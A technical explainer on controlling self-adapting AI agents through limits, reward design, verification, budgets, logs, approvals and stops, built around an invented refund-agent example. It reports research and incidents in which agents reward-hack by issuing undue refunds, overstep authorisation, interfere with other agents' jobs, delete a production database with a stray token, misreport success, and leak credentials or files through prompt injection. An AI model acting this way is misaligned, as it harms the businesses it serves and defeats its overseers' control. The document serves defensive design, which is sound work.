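# Layered controls for self-adapting agents: limits, rewards, verification, budgets, logs, approvals and stops

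## How self-adapting agents work and how they go wrong

A self-adapting agent is an AI system that acts through tools and uses feedback from its work to change its own weights, memory, tools or workflow. Research papers mostly call them self-evolving agents. Adaptation lets an agent learn about a company's products, customers and habits without manual retraining. But after a few weeks of adapting, the agent differs somewhat from the version that was tested, so an operator has to control both what it does and how it changes.

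### The agent loop

An agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot look up an order or move money on its own. It needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces rules on them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them built for programming, and summed up their common design as "agent = model + harness".

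The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, the standing instructions, any relevant memory and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a request to fetch an order record. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs it and adds the result to the prompt. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. The environment is whatever the tools read or change, such as a database, a payment system or a customer's inbox. Feedback is any signal about how the task went, such as a test result, a customer's rating or the model's own critique of its work.

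The smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has only about 100 lines of code. It runs a loop over one tool, which executes shell commands, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. OpenAI's Codex, near the other extreme, combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials. In both systems, the model only proposes an action and the harness carries it out. The harness can therefore enforce a rule whatever the model writes, while a rule that appears only in the prompt depends on the model following it.

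### The adaptation loop

A self-adapting agent has a second loop around the first. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the agent as a set of four changeable components, θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow). When the agent finishes a task it leaves behind a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations it met and actions it took, and receives feedback r. An update function f then produces the next version of the agent:

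θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The function f might be a training algorithm that adjusts weights, or a nightly script that asks the model to summarise the day's cases into notes. It runs after each task or each day, starting from the version of the agent it last produced. Designers choose f to maximise total utility over many tasks. Utility here normally means task performance, so the objective does not include safety. The agent's initial caution survives only where the updates happen to leave it unchanged or the feedback happens to reward it.

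There is one route of change for each component:

- Model: in Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, and the resulting rewards change the model's weights.
- Memory: Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", a process that reorganises what its Claude models have stored and corrects mistakes in it.
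- Tools: Voyager keeps a growing library of small programs and retrieves them for later tasks, as *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) recounts.
- Workflow: AFlow writes the agent's sequence of steps as code, tries out variations and uses the test results to guide the search for better ones.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) still divides the field this way, though real systems can take several routes at once. For example, the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own code, including its tools and workflow, around a model whose weights never change. Over 80 rounds of rewriting and testing, its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues ran it in a sandbox under human oversight and gave the agent no control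 over the procedure that selects which versions to build on.

Memory is probably the easiest of the four routes for an operator to overlook, because nobody retrains the model, its version number stays the same, and the whole change may be a few lines of text in a file.

### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues coined "misevolution" for self-adaptation that drifts in an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. It can happen without an attacker. They looked for it along all four routes, mostly by measuring the same system before and after it adapted.

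Their most striking result came from SE-Agent, a coding agent that keeps a memory of strategies distilled from its past attempts. They ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, let it work through 50 ordinary software problems three times, and then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without its memory and 54.4% with the memory in its prompt. The share that a judging model counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the answers given with memory fell into neither group, because the judge's scale has intermediate marks for irrelevant or partial code. The model's weights were the same throughout. The prompt carrying the memory also encouraged the model to learn from its earlier successes, so the fall in refusals reflects the combined effect of the memories and that encouragement.

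In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents running on seven models build up memory from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On harmful web-browsing tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the memory kept updating during use, GPT-4o reached 51%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, so the content of the memories caused the increase, not the longer prompt. No model returned to its original rate over hundreds of further steps.

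Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of successful work record how to get things done but rarely when to decline. An agent that reads three such memories before each step therefore has more reason to proceed. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests too.

Self-training had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute Zero models with the models they started from and found that safety fell on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter coding version gave safe answers to 70.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test set before self-training and 63.5% after it. Its refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

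For tools, the experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one for unpacking an archive. The second called for the same tool in a risky setting, such as an archive with a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In a little under half of those failures, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new setting required. These figures are not before-and-after comparisons, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from reuse. Agents did worse still when they took in other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects, and the most careful of six models refused to package only 7.28%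 of them.

After 20 rounds of optimisation on ordinary programming exercises, an AFlow system refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%. The workflow it had settled on looks harmless, since it only generates three answers and selects the best. But the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which is usually the most harmful one when the request is for malware.

The example closest to everyday business is a simulated customer-service agent, which Shao and colleagues ran for 100 rounds on Qwen2.5-72B. Another AI agent played the customers, and each rating went into the service agent's memory with the action that had earned it. The prompt also listed how often each action had succeeded. Behaviour on ten test queries stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs from the preceding ten rounds contain the cause, an unreasonable refund that had earned the agent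 a high rating. From then on, the agent favoured refunds whatever the customer had asked. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

A single simulation with ten test queries is weak evidence about when such a collapse happens. Shao and colleagues also built 40 cases by hand, in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a memory in which the wrong action had the better record. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, followed the misleading record in more than 60% of cases, and no model made the mistake without a memory. Because the cases were designed to mislead, the result shows how susceptible the models were but is little evidence of how often a real deployment would produce such a memory.

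A similar failure has happened outside the laboratory. DigitalToday, citing a CNBC report, quotes IBM vice president Suja Viswesan on a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. Viswesan attributed this to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, so the agent may not have learned this behavior.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are not estimates for an agent built on a current model. The mechanism is more likely to apply to current agents, because it depends on the update function and the feedback, which a better model does not change.

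### The running example

This invented example uses round numbers to make the effect of each control easy to work out. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that handles 1,000 tickets a day. The agent can read orders, reply to customers and issue refunds, and every night it rewrites its own memory using the day's tickets and customer ratings. Under the shop's policy, 5% of tickets qualify for a refund, at $40 each, so on a normal day the agent should issue 50 refunds totaling $2,000.

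One night the update goes wrong because several customers gave top ratings after receiving refunds they were not entitled to. The agent writes itself a note that a prompt refund resolves complaints well. The next day it refunds 20% of tickets, issuing 200 refunds worth $8,000. Only 50 of them were due, so the shop has paid $6,000 in refunds it did not owe. Each of the other 150 looks ordinary on its own because it went to a real customer, for a real order, and for the usual $40.

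### Why a check before deployment expires

Suppose the shop tested the agent thoroughly before launch, and it applied the refund policy correctly every time. The test was good evidence about θ₀, the version the shop launched. After 30 nights of updates, the shop is running θ₃₀, which nobody has tested.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption that an agent is safe on a given task if its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. This holds for an agent that forgets everything between tasks, but not for one whose stored records shape its later actions. The paper's examples include a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions.

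An agent's own adaptation can also weaken some safeguards. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a memory that keeps whatever helped with past tasks will tend to drop entries that matter for safety, since a warning seldom contributes to a success. Once the warning is gone, later versions of the agent have no record of the constraint. A filter with a fixed threshold for suspicious entries can also become less effective, because the agent's normal memories drift until a bad entry no longer stands out.

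Repeating the launch test every night would help, provided the test measures the right thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. On the day of the shop's 150 wrong refunds, average ratings would very likely rise because customers were pleased to get money, and a dashboard that tracked customer satisfaction would show the failure as an improvement.

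### Why one control is not enough

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. They gave the model a short round of additional safety training. For the other three routes, they changed the wording of instructions, for example by telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules.

| Route and measure (Shao and colleagues) | Before adapting | After adapting | After the remedy |
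|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe answers, Absolute Zero 7B base model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: refusals of malicious requests, SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools: refusals of projects with hidden malicious code, Qwen3-235B | no comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious requests, AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every remedy helped, but none fully solved the problem. On the three routes with a baseline measurement, safety remained below the baseline, and on the fourth the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. Shao and colleagues recommend combining several layers of safeguards, but describe even those as "necessary, but not sufficient".

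The shop's bad day shows why the layers must be different kinds of control. A cap on the size of each refund would have caught nothing, since every refund was the usual $40. A daily spending cap would have limited the loss, but it could not have distinguished the 50 customers who were owed money from the 150 who were not. Restoring the previous night's memory would have prevented further mistakes but recovered none of the $6,000.

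An operator has seven controls to combine:

- Limits, or capability bounds, restrict what the agent is able to do, and something outside the agent enforces them.
- Rewards are the feedback the agent adapts to, and the operator has to design them so that shortcuts do not pay.
- Independent verification checks results with evidence and judges that the agent does not control, where the judge or verifier may be a test, a program, another model or a person; the same principle applies at the release gate, the check that a changed version of the agent must pass before it may run.
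- Budgets are enforced caps on money, time, computing or number of actions.
- Logs record every action and every change the agent makes to itself, in a place where the agent cannot edit them.
- Approvals hold certain actions at an approval gate until a person allows them, above all irreversible actions, whose effects the operator can neither restore nor acceptably compensate.
- A global stop halts every running copy, sub-agent and scheduled job of the system with one command.

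Recovery can use rollback or compensation. Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its internal state. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as recovering a mistaken payment.

The seven controls provide less protection than they appear to if they all depend on the same thing. If the shop's refund check, spending counter and stop command all run on one server under a password that the agent can read, a single fault could disable all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and having more controls does not by itself protect against it.

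## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

To set up the controls, the operator first lists everything the agent can do. The operator should base this list on the tool definitions in the harness, because the agent's own account of its abilities may be incomplete. The list must also include changes the agent can make to itself, such as rewriting its memory. The operator then classifies each action by how fully they could recover from it, and many of the later controls depend on this classification.

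### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database record | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
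| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which the operator can delete again | Ask, or act within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Changing who has access to a folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Publishing a message | Never act autonomously |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions:

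- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever undoes the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log that contains a field's old value may meet the first condition, but having the log doesn't authorize anyone to restore the field. R2 is less strict because it only requires the operator to accept the difference that remains after compensation. An action with several effects is classified by the effect that is hardest to undo.

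### What a class leaves out

An action's reversibility class doesn't show how much harm the action does. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* therefore assesses stakes separately from reversibility. A thank-you email is irreversible and almost harmless, while a wrong charge that the shop later repays could still leave a customer unable to pay the rent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also separates the two. It recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions", so either property is enough to call for approval.

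Authorisation is separate too. Reading another customer's order is R0, but the agent may have no business doing it.

A class also doesn't show how likely a mistake is, because it describes what happens when a call succeeds as requested. It doesn't show how often the agent uses a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering. The irreversible share would be much higher for a customer-service agent that writes to someone on almost every ticket.

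### Arguments, unknown tools and labels

The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments, the values the agent passes to it. A database tool may read one row or delete a whole table. Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect and let the operator write rules that lower the class for particular arguments. In the shop, the refund tool might start at R3, with a rule that lowers it to R2 when the amount is a number no greater than 40. A call with no amount stays at R3.

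These rules should define narrowly what counts as safe, because a command can be dangerous without containing an obviously dangerous word. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. People and models both miss such details. When an AI assistant helped review the classes, it rated a browser search tool R0 because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

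A tool that nobody has classified defaults to R4. This matters more for a self-adapting agent than for a fixed one, because a self-adapting agent may write itself new tools. Each new tool needs a person's authorisation until the operator has examined it.

Tools often come with their own labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A missing hint defaults to the cautious answer. However, a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the operator should not lower an action's class based on hints from an untrusted server.

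Even honest labels can lead to different approval decisions. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and found comparable hints for 481 of them. When converted into classes, the hints were stricter than the registry for 85 tools and laxer for 33. If the harness required human approval for every tool classed R2 or higher, relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that needed it under the registry and add it for 41 that did not. Ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible had a read-only hint. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the hints cannot express compensation, so they never produce R2.

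The list of action classes belongs in the harness, where the agent's nightly updates cannot change it. Agents left to judge each action as it comes up do not reliably stop at harmful ones. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. They carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions, and in 81–89% of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked about the same action separately. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction changed abruptly from archiving one file to deleting everything in a folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success.

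### Hard cases

Deleting a public post removes the stored copy, but people may already have read or copied it. The third condition fails, so publishing is R4. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, no local exception can lower the class of a disclosure.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes and classifies email differently, as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. The paper aims to let users change their instructions midway through a task, and a correction is often good enough for that. A correction would also be enough if the email gave a wrong delivery date, but it would not help if the email contained another customer's address, so R4 seems the safer starting point.

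**A file that a colleague has since edited.** Suppose the agent edits a file, a colleague then changes another paragraph, and the operator discovers that the agent's edit was wrong. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to recover, using four versions of a test file:

| Situation | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
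| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

All four versions gave the same results. When the harness could not save a copy beforehand, the action fell back to R4 and the harness withheld the edit.

The same problem appeared in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and in SQLite, a small database. Git's documented undo worked after an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). But if a colleague had since made another commit, the same command removed that one from the history and left the agent's in place. If a merge was in progress, the undo also lost the record of it, although the registry had classed commits as R1. In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone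 had added since. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have counted the recovery as a success.

An operator relying on an R1 label should therefore test that the undo removes the mistake and keeps other people's later work. These experiments were small, with two test files or databases for each Git and SQLite scenario, and did not cover people writing at the same time.

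According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, an operator has only "a very short window" to cancel a card refund and must do it by hand in Stripe's web Dashboard. An agent that works through Stripe's programming interface normally can't cancel a card refund, because Stripe's *Cancel a refund* limits cancellation there to refunds still waiting for the customer to do something, and card refunds don't normally enter that state. Once cancellation is no longer possible, the shop has to charge the customer again, for instance by sending a payment link.

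The customer decides whether to pay, which points to R3. But R2 allows a bounded difference that the operator accepts, and the shop can lose at most $40 on a $40 refund. R2 is defensible for small refunds if the shop decides beforehand that it can bear the loss, but probably not for a $2,000 refund.

**A changed access right.** An administrator can reset a permission in seconds, but someone may already have used the access to read or copy files, and the reset doesn't undo that. Partly for this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access and credentials in R3, even when the old setting has been saved. A change that exposes private data to outsiders is R4.

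### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited their draft registry with AI assistance. In November 2026 they reported that Sufi had reviewed 150 of its tools. Sufi left two unrated for lack of evidence and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the other 148.

| Registry class | Tools in registry | Tools rated in review | Same class | Stricter | Laxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
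| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The two sets of ratings matched in 75 of 148 cases, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because neither set is known to be right and one author produced the second with AI help. The ratings mostly agreed at the two ends of the scale, while the review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a stricter class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which depend on the company using the tool. The agent makes R1 changes without asking first, so a mistaken R1 label is risky. An operator could reasonably treat every R1 in a published list as R2 until a test restoration has worked.

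The software applied the declared rules correctly in all 738 checks. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks did not test whether the rules are right.

To see what the classes would do in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Waghmare and Sufi also added a rule for data leaks. Once the agent has read data in a session, any call that could send data out becomes R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

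The harmful action was identifiable in 29 of the successful attacks. The system would have paused all 29, while a simpler policy that asks before every write would have paused 18. The system would have paused the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When such visits were counted as ordinary reads, its total fell to 18.

The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have produced 1,904 approval requests and the simpler policy 1,895. In the retail tasks, each would have produced 776 requests in 456 conversations, or about 1.7 per conversation. At that rate, the shop's 1,000 daily tickets would produce about 1,700 requests. The real number would probably be lower because many tickets need no change to an order, but few teams could carefully review even 850 requests a day. The obvious way to reduce the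 number is the pre-approved budget that the scheme allows for R2, which the replay did not use.

### Finding the undo path before acting

A fixed class cannot reflect everything about the current situation. A booking might be easy to cancel today and impossible to cancel tomorrow. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, address this by searching for an undo path just before each action. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed and assigns every entry a confidence w between 0 and 1. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks at the current state and tries to assemble a sequence of undo steps, π. Each step u gets a score φ(u):

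- An exact inverse scores w.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation that leaves some loss scores w × (1 − loss).
- A step with a permanent or external effect scores 0.

The weakest step sets the score of the whole sequence:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

The program blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, at a confidence of 0.95, a compensation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and fails. The program does not carry out the undo or simulate it in full, so the sequence it finds is only a plausible plan.

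Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains. Average task reward improved in 8 of the 18 model-domain combinations. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Most of the blocked retail actions were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are often entitled to request.

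Even the airline gains may have little to do with the undo paths. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that allowed only exact inverses. The airline domain had none, so the program blocked nearly every change, yet one model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full method. Simply doing less may have helped a weak agent. Kang and colleagues point out that the score measures recoverability, not safety or authorisation, so it is a poor reason to refuse an action outright, but it could help decide which actions need a person's approval.

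### The shop's actions

The shop can now class everything its refund agent does.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | R0 | It changes nothing |
| Rewrite memory, after the harness confirms a saved copy | R1 | The harness can put the old memory back |
| Refund up to $40 | R2 | The shop can ask for the money back and accepts the loss if the customer doesn't pay |
| Refund more than $40 | R3 | Recovery depends on the customer, and the shop has not accepted the loss |
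| Reply to a customer | R4 | The shop cannot make the customer unread it |
| Rewrite memory without a saved copy | R4 | There is nothing to restore |
| Use a tool that is not on the list | R4 | Nobody has examined its effects |

The R1 label for memory covers only the memory file. Any refund the agent issues because of a bad note has its own class.

The suggested policy works badly for replies, because a customer-service agent that may never write to customers on its own is useless. The shop could give standing permission for replies that contain only the customer's own order details. These replies still can't be undone, but the shop would allow them because the stakes are low.

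The R2 label for small refunds has a different weakness. It limits the loss from a single call but not the total loss over a day. Every refund on the shop's bad day would have been correctly classed R2, so the label is safe only with a cap on the total refunded.

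## Limiting what the agent can reach

The action classes describe how well the operator could recover from each of the agent's actions. They are only useful if the agent can't act outside the list. Capability bounds prevent that by restricting which files, networks, accounts and tools the agent can reach.

### An instruction is not a boundary

The cheapest limit is a rule in the prompt, but it works only when the model follows it.

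Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACT ON YOUR BEHALF, BEYOND YOUR AUTHORIZATION*, measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and developed them into 286 tasks across ten domains, including e-commerce and finance. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. In one, the agent may consult a programming forum but may not post there from the user's account. The agent was technically able to take the unauthorised actions in the test environment, but never needed them to finish the task. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted every task in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, making 6,864 runs in total.

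The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. It was about the same (19.1%) in runs where the agent completed the task. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6%). A filter that looks only for attacks would therefore miss many unauthorised actions.

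Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate. The 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday work, because every task is based on a known failure and puts the agent under some pressure. But the benchmark would also miss any unauthorised action that isn't on the task's list.

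*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes permitted actions from assigned ones. An action is permitted if the system will not stop it, and assigned if it is part of the work someone gave the agent. A violation is any permitted but unassigned action that changes something. Permitting only assigned actions is hard because companies grant permissions by role and rarely revise them, while assignments change with every ticket. For example, the shop's agent can refund any order, even though each ticket concerns one customer.

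In Kanchi's first simulation, two agents running on the same model prepared separate software releases, and each had a tool that could cancel the other's jobs. Each of three models played 52 episodes per condition. No agent interfered when its list of suggested actions left out the other agent's jobs, even though the tool was still available. When the agents were competing for reward and the list included those jobs and stated the consequences, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52.

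Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes across Kanchi's two simulations. They mostly cited harm and fairness as their reasons, and much less often cited the fact that the work belonged to someone else. Their restraint is encouraging, but it may not extend to unauthorised actions that look harmless. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped about as often when the action caused no direct harm as when it did.

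Kanchi then put a small program between the agents and a simulated queue of security incidents to block any action on an incident that the calling agent had not been assigned. Interference fell to zero, which was guaranteed because the program blocked exactly what the study counted. The agents also got more work done, which is a more informative result. Without the program, both agents resolved their incidents in 16 of 40 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. With it, they did so in all 40 episodes with each model. The check needed no model calls and added no delay.

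The shop's harness can apply the same rule by refusing a refund when the customer on the order differs from the customer on the ticket. This would stop the agent from refunding a stranger's order, but it would have allowed all 150 wrong refunds on the shop's bad day, because each went to the customer who had written in. Similarly, Kanchi found that agents could still exaggerate the severity of their own incidents to jump the queue.

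### Isolating the process

The outermost bound is the place where the agent's code runs. A container is a walled-off part of a computer that normally shares the core of the operating system with everything else on it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with an operating system of its own, so the separation is stronger but starting it takes longer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares three arrangements:

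| Arrangement | Cost of isolation | What the user must judge | What the agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers (claude.ai) | Starting a container | Nothing | The container, which lasts for one session |
| Sandbox on the user's machine, with approvals (Claude Code) | Very little delay | Shell commands | The local working folder |
| Virtual machine on the user's machine (Claude Cowork) | Starting a whole virtual machine | Nothing | The folders the user has shared |

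The temporary container is the safest for the user and also the most restrictive, because the agent has no lasting workspace and can't see the user's files. Claude Code needs those files because it is a programming agent, so its sandbox lets it read them but confines its writing to the working folder and blocks the network by default. A person can approve exceptions, which is reasonable when that person is a developer who understands the command. Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic did not want to rely on its users to judge shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders they choose to share.

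In the Claude Code arrangement, a process outside the sandbox decides, command by command, whether the sandbox applies, so a misleading prompt or a careless approval can let a command run outside it. The first version of Cowork avoided this by putting the whole agent inside a virtual machine. But whenever the machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also shut out customers' security software, so an operator who uses one has to plan separately for logs.

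In Anthropic's experience, the standard isolation software worked, and the failures were in parts its own engineers had built around it. A small company has even more reason to use established products.

The shop's customers can't supervise the agent, and answering a ticket doesn't require a shell or files from anyone's computer. A temporary container for each ticket would suit the agent well. The harness would stay outside the container and call the order and payment systems.

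### Choosing what the agent can see and write

A sandbox starts empty, and the operator mounts folders to make them visible inside it. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The shop could mount its refund policy read-only, so the agent can read it but not change it. The mode without deletion suits a folder of case notes, but the shop would still need a saved copy, because an agent that can write to a file may be able to replace its contents.

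The harness should also follow any symbolic links in a path before checking whether the agent may access the final location. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If the harness approves a link because it sits in a permitted folder and only then follows it, the agent can end up outside that folder.

### Closing the network

The safe default is to block every network connection, then open the few that the work requires. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, run without such a block, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so little marked them as an attack. Blocking the connection would have stopped the leak even when Claude complied.

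A list of approved addresses can permit more than the operator intends. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their domain was on its list. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload other files through that domain to an attacker's account. The network check allowed the traffic because the destination was approved, so the data left even though the sandbox worked as designed.

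Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function that anyone can reach through it. It therefore added a second check, which lets a request through only if it carries the credential issued to the virtual machine it came from.

The shop's payment provider may offer charges, payouts and changes to bank details at the same address as refunds. If the shop gives the sandbox open access to that address, the agent can attempt all of them. It is safer to keep the address off the sandbox's list and give the agent a single refund tool that takes an order and an amount. The harness then builds the request itself.

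### Keeping credentials out of reach

A credential is a password, key or token that proves a caller's identity to another system. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which model-written code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials into a vault outside the sandbox. When the model calls a tool, a proxy (a program that passes requests on) identifies the session, fetches the right credential from the vault and makes the call. The model receives the result but never the credential.

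Operators can also use narrow tokens, which are limited to certain functions, certain data and a short period. Anthropic warns against relying on them alone, because choosing a "harmless" token means guessing what the model can't do with it, and a more capable model may prove the guess wrong. The vault doesn't depend on that guess, but the agent can still make any request the proxy permits. An operator needs both, and the token inside the vault should be as narrow as the work allows.

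*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had configured a coding agent with explicit safety rules. During a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the production database and the backup in nine seconds.

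The storage belonged to Railway, a cloud provider, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's account. Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and the easiest path produced one with more access than the work needed. A token limited to the staging environment would not have given the agent access to production. The agent also could not have used the broad token if the file containing it had been outside the sandbox.

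Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane confirming it on April 27. The case also shows that an action's class can depend on its route. A volume deleted through Railway's web dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

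### Settings the agent cannot change

All of these limits are stored as settings, and an agent that can edit the settings can remove the limits. The settings therefore have to be kept outside everything the agent can write to, including the folders it uses to improve itself. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* describes how its NemoClaw product does this. NemoClaw fixes the file restrictions when it creates the sandbox, and it checks the agent's configuration folder against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. The page is a brief vendor description with no test results, but the design is sound and easy to copy.

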